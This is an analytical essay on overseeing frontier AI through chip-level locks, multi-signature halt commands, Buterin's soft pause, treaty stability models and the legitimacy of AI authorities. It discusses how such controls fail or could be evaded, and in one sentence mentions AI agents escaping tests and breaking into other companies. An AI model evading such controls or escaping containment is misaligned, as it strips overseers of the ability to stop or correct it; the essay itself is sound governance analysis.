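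**Vetoes.** If any major power could stop frontier development by refusing to sign, nobody could take a risk with global consequences without the others' consent. But a veto holder could demand unrelated concessions in return for its signature, and a veto can block urgent safety rules as well as abusive ones.

**Guaranteed baseline computing.** A chip whose rules or licence had expired could fall back on a small set of permitted uses, which the first report compares to a bill of rights. Small clusters could always run, and so could models the authorities had once approved as safe. A hospital might then keep its AI during a political dispute, although a large developer could no longer train new models. But nobody could reliably force owners to change the baseline, so a programming error, or permission for a model that later proved dangerous, might last as long as the chips. Gomes proposes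 a simpler way to soften a lockout. A chip that missed a compliance check would lose some abilities but would not shut down at once.

If chip owners could decline any update, the rules on their chips could only loosen, because owners would install only the updates that gave them more freedom. This would prevent a future government from adding surveillance to chips already in use, but it would also prevent an honest regulator from responding to a new danger or forcing owners to fix a security flaw. The first rules would therefore have to be very strict, perhaps banning all large workloads except those on an approved list. Governments would probably accept that only after a serious accident.

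The chips might instead reject certain kinds of future rule, such as any requirement to report to an authority. For this to work, engineers would have to define "backdoor" or "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to detect one. They would also have to write the code without errors the first time, because nobody could update it. The politicians who set the rules would have to agree to limit their own power.

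### How many signatures a halt should need

Many of these designs use k-of-n approval, in which an action needs signatures from at least k of n key holders. Raising k makes abusive actions harder but necessary ones easier to block. Suppose five bodies hold keys to a halt command, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of capture. A captured body signs abusive halts and refuses to sign necessary ones, while the others always judge correctly.

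If one signature is enough (k = 1), an abusive halt is possible whenever at least one body is captured. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If all five must sign (k = 5), a single captured body can block a needed halt, so the chance of that failure is also 41 per cent. With k = 3, either failure requires at least three captured bodies:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or 0.86%

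| Signatures needed | Chance that an abusive halt is possible | Chance that a needed halt can be blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Three signatures are best if an abusive halt and a missed necessary halt are equally bad. If occasions for abusive and necessary halts are equally common, two signatures become better once a missed halt is more than nine times as bad as an abusive one. Someone who fears extinction from AI would easily consider a missed halt that much worse.

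These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the bodies fail independently. Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance that something captures all five at once. With k = 3, each failure then has a probability of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086, or about 2.8 per cent, more than three times the earlier figure. Adding two more bodies and requiring four of seven signatures reduces this only to 2.3 per cent. Keeping five bodies but halving the shared risk reduces it to 1.8 per cent.

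The independence of the keyholders therefore matters more than their number. Five agencies are not independent if one president can dismiss all their heads. The two agencies that held the Clipper chip's keys, for example, both belonged to the US executive branch. Five governments are not independent either if they keep their keys on the same company's equipment or take advice from the same AI model.

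Requiring more signatures on an operating licence makes a chip easier to stop, because the chip stops when signatures are missing. If all five bodies must sign, any one of them can stop the chip by refusing, whereas if one signature is enough to renew the licence, the chip stops only when all five refuse. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions both versions. Aarne and Petrie suggest the one-signature version as a protection against abuse, but it would also let a single friendly government keep a dangerous developer's chips running.

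Real key holders would also make honest mistakes, and some might be unreachable in an emergency. A key holder that doesn't answer has the same effect as one that refuses, so a halt that must happen within hours needs either a low k or staff on duty around the clock.

### A weekly signature for all chips or none

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a way to make it hard for governments to exempt themselves from a pause. He wrote in *d/acc* (2025) that armed forces are the most likely cause of a catastrophe involving superintelligent AI, and that governments usually exempt them from safety laws. He would prefer to make developers and users legally liable for harm, but describes a "soft pause" in case something stronger is needed. It would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years, to give people time to prepare.

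Under Buterin's scheme, every new industrial AI chip would contain a security module that needed weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would be the same for every chip, so nobody could practically authorise one chip without authorising all the others. Chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would rule out secret approvals. The scheme would exempt consumer devices, and Buterin expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage governments from including them.

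A soft pause would prevent several of the abuses described earlier. An official could not use it to punish one company, sell approvals for favours or cut off a particular country. A leader could not use it to halt rivals' models while the state's own models kept running on the same kind of chip. But a government with its own chip factories might secretly make chips without the module, so Buterin would add random inspections.

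The scheme protects much better against neglect than against unnecessary halts. If each body again has an independent 10 per cent chance of capture, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that all three are captured. Otherwise, any honest body can start a needed pause by withholding its signature. But there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one body is captured and can stop the world's industrial AI without good reason. The stoppage would also hit that body's own supporters, which might deter it. A soft pause is far too blunt for an incident involving one rogue system, because it would cut off every hospital and power company that relied on the chips.

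Buterin calls both of his strategies stopgaps because he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

### When rivals would keep a treaty

Rival powers will share control of AI chips only while each expects to do better by cooperating than by cheating. Aarne and Petrie model two equally placed rivals that have agreed to limit AI development. If one cheats, the other leaves the agreement on finding out, and an unrestricted race follows. Neither gains by cheating first as long as

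U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

- **U(W)** is the value of winning the race, on a scale where keeping the agreement is worth 1.
- **P(doom)** is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a major war or loss of control over AI.
- **P(W|D)** is the probability that a state wins the race if it was the first to defect, meaning to cheat.

The left-hand side is the expected value of cheating, because the model gives both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for U(W) and 10 per cent for P(doom). Since 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 and 1 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.74, the agreement is stable if the first state to cheat has less than about a 74 per cent chance of winning. The main text of their report rounds this to 75 per cent, at which the expected value of cheating would be about 1.01, just above the threshold of 1.

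If cheating came to light immediately, neither side would have a head start and each would have about a 50 per cent chance. Verification can therefore be imperfect, as long as it exposes a secret project before the head start raises the cheating side's chances from 50 to 74 per cent.

The limit depends on the assumptions. If winning is worth 2, it drops from 74 to 56 per cent. Aarne and Petrie base their 10 per cent partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. But the decision depends on what political leaders believe, and for a leader who sees no danger, the limit is 67 per cent. Leaders would also probably prefer defeat by a human rival to extinction. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the original limit falls from 74 to 68 per cent.

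At the other extreme, if P(doom) is greater than 1 − 1/U(W), cheating isn't worthwhile even for a state that is certain to win. If U(W) is 1.5, this threshold is 33 per cent. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/U(W), which is correct only when U(W) is 2.

A country that is ahead may not want to join. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and values victory at 1.5, it would join only if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at above about 17 per cent, or if its rival offered concessions.

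Aarne and Petrie expect a verification-only regime to be more stable than one with automatic rules. Under verification only, a state that catches its rival cheating can respond at once, because its own chips have no restrictions. Under automatic rules, a state that had secretly found a way around the locks could race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked. However, the collapse of a verification-only regime would free a huge number of chips for a sudden race. If Aarne and Petrie are right about stability, verification only may last longest as well as giving an abusive authority the least power.

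A stable agreement can still be unfair. The model includes only two governments, and both could keep their promises to each other while denying chips to third countries or surveilling their own citizens.

### How ready the hardware is

The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are generally the least mature. Nobody has built a complete flexHEG. In April 2026 Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and rated flexHEG proofs and built-in off-switches as plausible but lacking working prototypes. Requiring signatures from several parties for a training run ranked lower, as speculative. Nobody has settled how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories or what should happen when one doesn't respond.

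Some of the necessary parts already exist. Nvidia's H100 chip has a protected mode that can sign statements about the software it is running, but Ansari reports that this did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips. Frontier training uses thousands of chips. Intel sold processors with a similar protected area, called SGX, but researchers repeatedly broke into it. A guarantee processor would be easier to protect than thousands of security blocks spread across a chip, but one successful attack on it would defeat the whole device. The guarantee processor might also slow the chip, and no published work shows by how much.

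Ansari argues that no device can resist a determined state forever, so designers should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. This is more realistic than trying to prevent all tampering, but it works only if inspectors can visit the chips.

If flexHEGs take as long to develop and spread as the tamper-proof meters that Ansari describes, chips with these protections would not be common until mid-2032 at the earliest. Older chips would keep running alongside them. Gomes compares this with the phase-out of leaded petrol, which worked although old cars stayed on the road for years. The comparison understates the risk from old AI chips, because one dangerous model trained on them could do enormous harm.

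### Keys, rules and factories

Cryptography can show that a particular key signed a command, but not that the right person held the key. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a design for AI agents, places the authority to govern them in the key that signs licences, so whoever controls that key controls the system. Frazier warned in October, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), that lawmakers' plans for kill switches left it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Giving keys to five governments may protect each government from the other four, but it does little to protect citizens from their own government.

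Someone also has to write the rules that the chips enforce. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026) points out that emergency shutdown systems are standard in refineries and chemical plants. Sensors in those plants can measure a dangerous pressure. A guarantee processor can prove that a certain model used a certain amount of computing, but not that the result harmed anyone. A model that searches software for flaws does the same calculations whether the user wants to repair the software or attack it. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about that kind of work in June, and flexHEGs could not have settled the disagreement. A chip could require a minimum score on a safety test, but people would still have to choose the test and the score.

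Finally, the keys and rules are useless if someone sabotages the devices at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose that rival states station observers in the factories, that independent laboratories test every guarantee processor, and that customers receive chips at random so that a saboteur can't predict where a faulty one will go. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If 1,000 devices had been altered, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. With 100 altered devices it would be about 10 per cent, and with one device only 0.1 per cent. Sampling would therefore be fairly good at exposing a large secret training project but very poor at preventing the theft of a model, which might take only one altered device.

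The design could also contain a hidden weakness. Many people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened an encryption standard called Dual_EC_DRBG. Publishing the design and having rivals review every choice would make such a weakness harder to hide. If rivals still didn't trust each other, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors agreed. Aarne and Petrie think this might be tolerable even if it doubled the security overhead from, say, 5 to 10 per cent. But a bloc could then stop any chip by making its processor disagree on command. If each of two blocs had an independent 10 per cent chance of capture, the chance that at least one could abuse this hidden switch would be 19 per cent.

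## What would make an AI authority legitimate

Dividing the keys to AI chips among several governments makes the power to halt AI harder to misuse, but it doesn't justify giving those governments that power. Philosophers treat this as a problem of legitimacy. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of the word. In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule, meaning to make rules and penalize those who break them. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people widely believe that it has that right.

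An authority is effective if people do what it orders, whether or not it has the right to give those orders. The German occupiers' order to register Dutch Jews was highly effective, although they had no right to give it. Conversely, a safety agency properly set up by a parliament might have the right to stop a dangerous model but no engineers able to find it.

A legitimate authority can make bad decisions. Its right to rule gives people a reason to comply even with orders they disagree with. A developer that obeyed a safety agency only when it agreed with the agency's orders would be treating the agency as an adviser. Buchanan and Keohane set their standard for legitimacy lower than full justice because people disagree too much about what justice requires, and because progress towards it needs working institutions.

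### Whom the public trusts

The sociologist Max Weber traced belief in authority to tradition, faith in a leader and trust in legal rules, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). With no tradition behind it, a new AI agency would depend mostly on its legal rules and the reputation of its staff.

Three American surveys from 2026 measured public opinion on AI regulation or AI companies: Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence*, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. Quotation marks in the table show the pollster's exact words, and the rest is paraphrase.

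| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Has the government done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Should "the federal government" or "state governments" "take the lead on regulating" AI? | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |
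| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, not at all 45% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Navigator Research, October | Which three bodies do you most trust to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organisation 21%, none 17% |

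Few Americans trust the companies, and the public is divided on whether to trust the government. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 44 per cent had a lot of or some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 47 per cent had little or none. Experts outside government and industry did best in Navigator's survey, but they cannot halt anything unless a government gives them the power.

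Results also depend on how the question is asked. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a Harris survey in which 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, more than twice the share that chose a new federal agency in Navigator's survey. Navigator made people choose from a list, and the word "bipartisan" may have reassured some of Harris's respondents. None of these questions was about who should be able to switch off a running model, so the answers are weak evidence of public support for that power.

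### Three accounts of the right to rule

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power without consenting. He accepted tacit consent, but held that even consent could not legitimise a ruler who broke natural law. Few people explicitly agree to be governed, so in modern democracies citizens instead elect a legislature, which authorises an agency by statute.

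This authorisation may be weak for AI. If a statute lets officials block "unsafe" models, the officials decide what counts as unsafe, and voters have little influence over their decision. Buchanan and Keohane expect this problem to be worse in international bodies, where more steps separate voters from officials. They add that many governments violate their own citizens' rights and have no legitimacy to give a treaty. Weak democracies may also sign because staying out would harm them too much, as with the World Trade Organization. A country that needed American or Chinese chips would be in the same position with an AI treaty.

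In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that an authority has a rightful claim to obedience from people who would act better on the reasons they already have by obeying it than by judging for themselves. Its orders then replace their own weighing of those reasons.

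A developer has a strong reason not to release a model that would help someone build a biological weapon, whether or not it cares. Commercial pressure may distort its judgement, and it can closely examine only its own models. An agency that had tested every company's models might judge the danger better, and the developer would then do the right thing more often by obeying it.

On this account, an agency has authority only within its expertise. Raz also requires that getting the right answer matter more than deciding for oneself. Decisions about biological weapons easily meet that condition, but decisions about which political opinions a chatbot may express probably don't.

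The normal justification thesis does not cover how an authority came to power, so a competent dictatorship might satisfy it. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that the thesis does not explain what makes democratic authority legitimate. Rondel (2012) agrees in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that good outcomes cannot fully explain democratic authority. But popular support may not be enough either. The philosopher Fabienne Peter gives the example of an elected government that fails to protect its people from climate change. An elected government that ignored clear evidence of a dangerous AI model would be a similar case.

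Buchanan and Keohane designed their standard for international bodies. They presume that such a body is illegitimate unless democracies that respect rights continue to consent to it. It should also meet three criteria:

- Minimal moral acceptability: it does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights.
- Comparative benefit: it provides something people could not get without it, and no practical alternative would do much better.
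- Integrity: its conduct roughly matches its stated procedures and goals.

The United Nations' Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq raised doubts about its integrity because more than half the companies involved paid kickbacks or illegal surcharges to Saddam Hussein and his associates.

Buchanan and Keohane also want outsiders to be able to contest an institution's terms, including whom it answers to. The World Bank was highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donors. Outsiders often cannot see misconduct directly, so a persistent refusal to release information counts against an institution, just as a buyer suspects a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. An institution that fails one criterion may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough and it can correct itself.

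In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that discussions of AI governance concentrate on good outcomes and neglect fair procedure. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to work out whether those with power over them use it properly. On Lazar's view, an agency that used an AI monitor to identify dangerous models would have to explain how the monitor affected its decisions.

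Gomes is more concerned with countries that lack computing power. He cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer the processors AI needs. If an authority restricted open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, other countries might turn to unmonitored suppliers. A strict authority could then make AI harder to supervise and so fail the test of comparative benefit.

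### Eight conditions that outsiders can check

These accounts disagree about what ultimately justifies authority, but together they support eight practical conditions:

1. A statute or treaty grants the power and limits it clearly enough for a judge to find that an order exceeds it.
2. The authority publishes its standards before applying them, so that developers know what they must do.
3. Each order includes reasons that someone outside the authority can compare with the standards.
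4. The authority treats like cases alike, which outsiders can check by comparing decisions on models with similar test results.
5. Someone whom the authority does not control can overturn its decisions soon enough to matter.
6. The rules also bind the overseer's own AI projects.
7. Foreigners whom a decision affects can object and receive an answer.
8. A separate body can remove officials who abuse their power, but not officials who merely make an unwelcome decision.

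Independent appeal probably deserves the most weight, because a judge can enforce several of the other conditions. But an authority could meet all eight and still misjudge every model. On Raz's account, its competence should therefore be tested too, for example by comparing its past decisions with what later happened.

### Lessons from the International Atomic Energy Agency

Gomes wants an international AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Most of the agency's inspections check compliance with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. The other members must give up nuclear weapons and let the agency check all their nuclear material, while the five choose which of their sites to offer for inspection.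 In return, the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and all members promised to cooperate on peaceful nuclear technology.

This unequal arrangement may have done a lot of good. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Military alliances and the cost of building a bomb explain part of that difference. The arrangement does worse on integrity, because all five still have their weapons decades after promising to negotiate disarmament. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and the other states lost much of their leverage over the five. An AI treaty that gave a few powers special rights should therefore expire unless the other members renew it.

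The International Atomic Energy Agency has sometimes stood up to its most powerful member. In March 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States had relied on the alleged purchase in its case against Iraq. It later opposed a third term for ElBaradei, but he won one anyway. The agency could contradict Washington because it had its own inspectors and experts, although it could not prevent the invasion.

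The International Atomic Energy Agency's record on equal treatment is mixed. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium, and the agency's 35-member board expressed serious concern but did not report the country to the Security Council. The board did report Iran in 2006. Iran had hidden a much larger programme for much longer, but critics could reasonably ask whether being an American ally had helped South Korea.

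A state can take many disputes with the agency to arbitration, but not a finding by the board that inspectors are unable to verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, even though that finding can lead to sanctions.

The agency has also learned from failure. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme because they mainly checked sites that Iraq had declared. In 1997 its board approved a model agreement giving inspectors wider access, but each state decides whether to accept it.

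### Three possible AI authorities

The table applies the eight conditions to a licensing agency created by statute, a treaty body run by the United States and China, and a safety board inside an AI company. The entries are judgements about typical designs, and many could improve if the rules setting up each body were better drafted.

| Condition | Licensing agency | Treaty body | Company safety board |
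|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Yes | Yes, but only over states that join | Mostly the company's own rules |
| Published standards | If the statute requires them | Likely, because each power wants to bind the other | If the company chooses |
| Reasons | Yes, except in secret cases | To the two powers, perhaps not to the public | Optional |
| Like cases | Courts can compare decisions | Doubtful for allies of either power | Only within one company |
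| Independent appeal | Yes, but often slow | Only if the treaty creates a tribunal | Usually none |
| Binds the overseer | Not if security agencies are exempt | Only if each power can inspect the other | Yes |
| Voice for foreigners | Weak | Weak outside the two powers | Weak |
| Removal for abuse | Possible, but a president may protect allies | Each power decides about its own officials | Directors or shareholders decide |

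A licensing agency could do far better than the June order against Anthropic, which came without published standards, detailed reasons or independent review. Such an agency's most obvious weakness is its treatment of foreigners. A government could easily improve that treatment by publishing proposed rules, inviting comments from abroad and answering the main objections. Buchanan and Keohane recommend adapting this procedure from domestic administrative law.

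The treaty body would be accountable to the wrong people, much like the World Bank. The United States and China could each punish it for neglecting their interests, while a country that lost access to AI could only complain. Even the IAEA is more accountable than this, because its members elect most of its board. On Buchanan and Keohane's account, China's consent would add nothing to the body's legitimacy because China is not a democracy. The consent of democracies other than the United States would add something, provided they could refuse without losing their supply of chips.

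A company safety board has one advantage over the other two, because it exists to restrain the company's own models. But legal authority may not be enough to make a board effective. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and told the public only that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Most of the staff threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was returning, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. A fuller explanation might not have saved their positions, but without one they had little chance of persuading the staff.

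A company can accept review by a board that publishes its reasons, as Facebook has done with its Oversight Board for decisions about users' posts and accounts. In May 2021 the board upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's account but criticised Facebook for making it indefinite, a penalty that the company's rules did not include. An AI company could create a similar board to review shutdowns and the disconnection of customers. The company would still decide what the board could review, so the board could supplement a public regulator but not replace it.

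### Secret evidence

Buchanan and Keohane support a "very strong but rebuttable presumption of transparency". They argue that public discussion can correct the harm of too much openness, but voters cannot respond to secret decisions by officials who don't answer to them. That reasoning does not fully apply to dangerous AI, because discussion cannot undo the publication of working instructions for a biological weapon.

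Officials should still have to justify withholding each piece of information. They could hide the method of an attack but publish the legal basis for an order, the standard the model failed and the kind of harm they fear. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that governments must tell terrorism suspects held without trial enough about the allegations to instruct the special advocates who see the secret evidence. Officials could give an AI developer a summary with a similar level of detail.

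Some information also needs to stay secret only for a limited time. Once engineers have fixed a software flaw and users have installed the fix, officials have much less reason to hide how an AI model exploited it. An independent reviewer could set a date for releasing the evidence and require officials to justify any extension.

### Orders within hours

Raz's account is most persuasive in an emergency. People in a burning building usually do better to follow a firefighter's instructions than to study the floor plan. Similarly, a data-centre operator with an hour to stop a spreading model might do better to obey a competent agency than to investigate for itself.

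Operators need some evidence that the agency is competent. The agency could publish how many of its emergency orders reviewers later upheld. Operators would have good reason to obey first and argue afterwards if reviewers had upheld 18 of 20 orders, but much less if they had upheld only five. A new agency would have no record, but it could test its staff on past incidents mixed with false alarms and publish the results.

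Of the eight conditions, only full reasons and an appeal need to wait until after an emergency order. The agency can publish its standards long beforehand.

### An effective but undemocratic authority

Suppose a body run by the United States and China reliably stopped dangerous training runs but gave nobody else a say. On Raz's account, it might have authority over those training runs. On a strict democratic account, it would have no authority over people outside the two countries, or over Chinese citizens, who cannot vote their government out. Buchanan and Keohane's standard might allow provisional support if the alternative were bad enough and the body were willing to reform.

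Provisional support for the body seems the most reasonable response to a real danger. Other countries would have good reason not to sabotage it and to follow its narrow rules on catastrophic risks, but no similar reason to obey it on trade or political speech, or to let it keep its power permanently.

It would also be hard to confirm that the authority was effective. If no catastrophe happened, its inspectors might have prevented one, or the projects they stopped might have been harmless. An authority that controlled all the evidence could claim success either way. Scientists from other countries should therefore be able to examine a sample of the stopped projects, and if the authority refused to let them, that would be a reason to withdraw support.

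## Weighing misaligned AI against abuse of oversight

A power to halt AI can meet every test of legitimacy and still be too dangerous to create. Whether it is too dangerous depends on how likely misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe, how much the power would reduce that risk, and how likely someone is to use the power to entrench a tyranny.

### A break-even rule

Suppose misalignment has a probability m of causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and a control measure removes a fraction r of that risk. The measure also adds a probability a of entrenched abuse, in which an overseer uses its power to make itself almost impossible to remove. If that abuse is d times as bad as the AI catastrophe, the measure is worth having on these grounds when

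r × m > a × d

With m = 10% and r = 30%, the measure lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 3 percentage points. If abuse would be as bad as the AI catastrophe, the measure is worth having as long as it adds less than 3 points of abuse risk. The limit rises to 6 points if abuse is half as bad, and drops to 1.5 if it is twice as bad.

The rule leaves out ordinary drawbacks, such as delayed medical research, and lesser abuses, such as a ministry punishing one company. Nobody has measured any of its four quantities. It is still useful for finding out why two people disagree about an oversight measure.

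### Estimates of the danger

The table lists some well-known estimates for m. The first two come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Scher and colleagues cite the survey of researchers and the figures from Amodei and from Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with strong records (median) | 0.38% | AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
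| AI specialists in the same tournament (median) | 3% | The same |
| Researchers at leading AI conferences, 2023 | 38% of them gave at least 10% | An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI turns out catastrophic |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026 | Above 10% | Extinction within a decade |

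The highest figure is more than 60 times the lowest. If r is 30 per cent and the harms are equally bad, the tolerable increase in abuse therefore ranges from about 0.1 to 7.5 percentage points.

The estimates differ partly because people were answering different questions. Amodei's figure could include a dictatorship built with AI, so using it for m could count some abuse as misalignment. The forecasters answered before ChatGPT existed, and long before AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other companies. People who choose to work on AI safety were probably more worried than average to begin with. Ten per cent is a reasonable working figure, but the evidence does not rule out 1 or 25 per cent.

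Estimates of abuse are much rarer. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours ranks such concentration among the most pressing problems in the world, but is highly uncertain about its scope. Even a good estimate of the overall danger of tyranny would not give *a*, which is only the part of that danger that a particular measure adds.

### Four corrections

Oversight gives less protection if the overseer might be captured. If there is a 20 per cent chance of capture, and a captured overseer prevents nothing, then r falls from 30 to 24 per cent. If misaligned AI and abuse of oversight would do equal harm, the largest tolerable increase in the probability of abuse falls from 3 percentage points to 2.4.

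Abuse can also happen without the measure, which is why Scher and colleagues consider their treaty safer than the present course. Suppose the treaty adds 2 points of risk that inspectors and officials entrench themselves, but removes 3 points of risk that a company or leader uses superintelligence to do the same. Then a is −1, and the treaty passes the test no matter how bad tyranny is. This is probably the best argument for a pause to offer someone who fears tyranny more than rogue AI. The argument fails if the treaty exempts secret government projects, because a leader could then build the superintelligence anyway.

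The risks are also correlated. A hypothetical country is equally likely to turn out careful or reckless. In the careful version, the misalignment risk is 4 per cent and the measure removes half of it. In the reckless version, the risk is 16 per cent and the measure removes only a tenth, because officials ignore or misuse it. The averages are still 10 and 30 per cent, but the measure now prevents an average of 1.8 percentage points of risk, rather than the 3 points found by multiplying those averages. The measure works worst where the misalignment risk is highest, which is also where officials are most likely to abuse it.

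Finally, some tyrannies end, unlike extinction. Suppose one in five entrenched regimes lasts forever and is as bad as extinction, while the rest eventually fall and are a tenth as bad. Then d is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and a measure that prevents 3 points of AI risk can add as much as 10.7 points of abuse risk before it does more harm than good. If it prevents only 1.8 points, as in the correlated example, the limit is 6.4. But if a permanent tyranny would be five times as bad as extinction, d is 1.08, and the limit returns to about where it started.

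### Bostrom on extreme surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when a danger would be great enough to justify watching everyone. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, threats of punishment would not stop them all, so the state would have to catch them while they were preparing.

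Bostrom describes one possible system, in which everyone would wear cameras and microphones around the neck, AI would check the recordings as they arrived, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. If this cost $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global output.

Critics often take this as a proposal, as a commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains. Bostrom gives no overall verdict. He thinks the danger of black balls is a reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, and that this reason strengthens roughly in proportion to the probability that such a ball exists. That is close to saying that the case depends on m. He also warns that a surveillance system kept on standby would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests starting with partial measures, such as tracking dangerous biological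 materials and checking who buys them.

His argument for building the system early is less convincing. He points out that nobody could set it up overnight, and that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. The argument works only if a government facing a crisis keeps the careful project's safeguards. Governments have often discarded such limits in emergencies, and this one would already have a finished system.

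For now, an overseer of frontier AI can watch data centres instead of people, which isn't possible with homemade bombs. This may not last. If the computing needed keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a run that needs 10,000 chips today will fit within the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored sites in just under six years. A single invention could shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought roughly two years' worth of progress.

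Scher and colleagues do not want governments to monitor home computers, and doubt that they could. They would instead restrict the research that makes AI training cheaper, which they think is practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do it. Their treaty would therefore leave most computer users alone, but some scientists would have to account for their research as well as their computers.

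### Caplan on lasting tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan treats permanent tyranny as comparable with other global catastrophes. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he examines why the worst regimes of the twentieth century ended. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed course under new leaders, although those two regimes had been most secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people.

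Caplan argues that senior officials lost faith in their own system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could keep its officials from learning this by isolating itself, but it would then fall behind its rivals and become easy to defeat. A totalitarian world government would have neither problem, because there would be no freer countries for its officials to envy and no rivals to defeat it.

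Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits that these are guesses. By his figures, a pause treaty that made a single world government 12 percentage points more likely would add roughly 3 points to the chance of lasting tyranny, which is the limit in the original example.

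The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose is far from world government, because the United States and China would remain rivals and each could still embarrass the other. Caplan would probably answer that the treaty might lead to world government anyway. He argues that a world environmental agency strong enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. He also thinks that a few totalitarian states dividing the world between them could be nearly as stable as a single totalitarian world government.

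In a 2008 post on Econlib, he warned that people who want a world government to prevent catastrophes could be making a greater one more likely. But his chapter accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without decisive action. So he and advocates of a pause agree on the form of the trade-off and disagree mainly about m. His reason is that few past problems turned out to be as intolerable as people thought at the time. That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, but it cannot be decisive, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction.

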